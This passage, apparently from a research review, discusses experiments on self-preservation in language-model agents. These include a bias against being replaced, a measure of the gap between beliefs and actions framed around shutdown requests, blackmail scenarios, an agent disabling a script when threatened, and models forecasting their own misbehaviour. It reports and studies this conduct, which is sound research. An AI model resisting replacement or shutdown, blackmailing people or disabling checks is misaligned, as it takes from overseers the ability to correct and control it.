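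The bias against being replaced shrank as the replacement's advantage grew, which is what we would expect from a preference that trades performance against survival. If talk of replacement triggered a drive, the bias should have been equally strong however large the advantage was. But these rates are averages over many cases, and a model that switches abruptly from refusing replacement to accepting it, at a different point for each wording, would produce the same smooth curve. Part of the reluctance was also ordinary caution, because models judging as outsiders often kept the old system when the advantage was small.

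The bias also depended on how the prompt described the replacement. For one version of Qwen3-30B, it fell from 77% to 68% when the replacement was described as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned a competitor. A stable preference for survival could explain the fall if the agent regards a fine-tuned successor as partly itself, while a drive model would attribute it to a weaker cue. More reasoning usually reduced the bias, for example from 70% to 38% in gpt-oss-20b, although some reasoning models also identified the prompts as tests.

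### Measuring beliefs, values and actions separately

All these experiments infer what an agent wants from what it does. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure beliefs and values separately in gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. They inferred its values from its choices using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that best explain the observed actions. They then compared the action it took with the best action given those beliefs and values.

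Their measure divides the expected loss from an action into two parts:

expected loss = belief-action gap + value of knowing the true state

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a shutdown request is genuine and a 40% chance that it is forged. Stopping is worth 10 if the request is genuine and 0 if it is forged, while continuing is worth 0 if it is genuine and 10 if it is forged. Stopping has an expected value of 6 and continuing has an expected value of 4, so an agent that continues has a belief-action gap of 2. If it knew whether the request was genuine, it could always get 10, so its expected loss from continuing is 6. Of that loss, 4 is due to uncertainty and 2 is due to acting against its own beliefs and values, as a drive might make it do.

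In 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made the model act before reasoning and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The value of knowing the true state rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so the model's greater consistency did not come from a clearer picture of its position. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

The estimates of what the model valued are rough. They predicted only 29% of new actions before the model reasoned and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. Much of the gap may therefore come from errors in these estimates. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

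The method could also miss a drive for self-preservation. If a drive makes an agent resist every time it reads about deletion, anyone who infers the agent's values from its actions will conclude that it values resisting, and will find little gap between its values and its behaviour. Inferring values only from calm choices would not distinguish a drive from a state-dependent preference, because either could make the agent depart from those values under threat. It would be better to infer values from some choices made under threat, then test whether they predict others in which the stakes are different.

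### Models' forecasts of their own conduct

A model that could forecast its own behaviour would make several of these tests easier, and would have the foresight needed to prepare. Blandfort and Pawar compared forecasts with measured behaviour for nine models, three of them in two reasoning settings, on nine sets of tests. When given only a general description of the situation, the models made forecasts of their own rates that hardly correlated with the real ones (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But forecasts about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well (0.28), and the average of other models' forecasts about themselves did better (0.35). The forecasts seem to reflect general information about AI assistants, with little that is specific to the model making them.

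Other findings are mixed. For each model separately, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares how strongly the model agreed with statements about its preferences with how it behaved in matching situations. For several traits, stronger agreement tended to go with less of the trait in the model's behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own answers did better than other models trained to predict those same answers. It also describes a rival explanation, that models simply predict similar models best. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, forecasts improved narrowly, but the training also changed the behaviour.

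Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This difference looks more like favourable self-description than a hot-cold empathy gap, because a calm forecaster who cannot imagine being threatened should also underestimate harmful behaviour by other agents.

No part of the comparison was designed to test for an empathy gap, since the researchers did not vary the model's state when it made its forecast. The blackmail scenarios come closest, because some forecasters saw the complete set of emails, including the threat. They still predicted misbehaviour rates of almost zero for themselves. An empathy gap can't explain their error if reading the emails was enough to put them in a hot state, but it might if they were still in a cold state.

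A direct test would ask the model to forecast its behaviour with and without a threat, once while it is threatened and once while it is safe, and then measure what it does in each condition. Take the agent that disables the script in 10% of trials when safe and 50% when threatened. With a projection bias of α = 0.5, it would average the two utilities and forecast 25% whenever it predicted its behaviour in the condition it was not in. That forecast would be too low when the agent was safe and predicting its behaviour under threat, and too high when it was threatened and predicting its behaviour when safe. A model whose only bias was towards describing itself favourably would forecast too little resistance in both cases.
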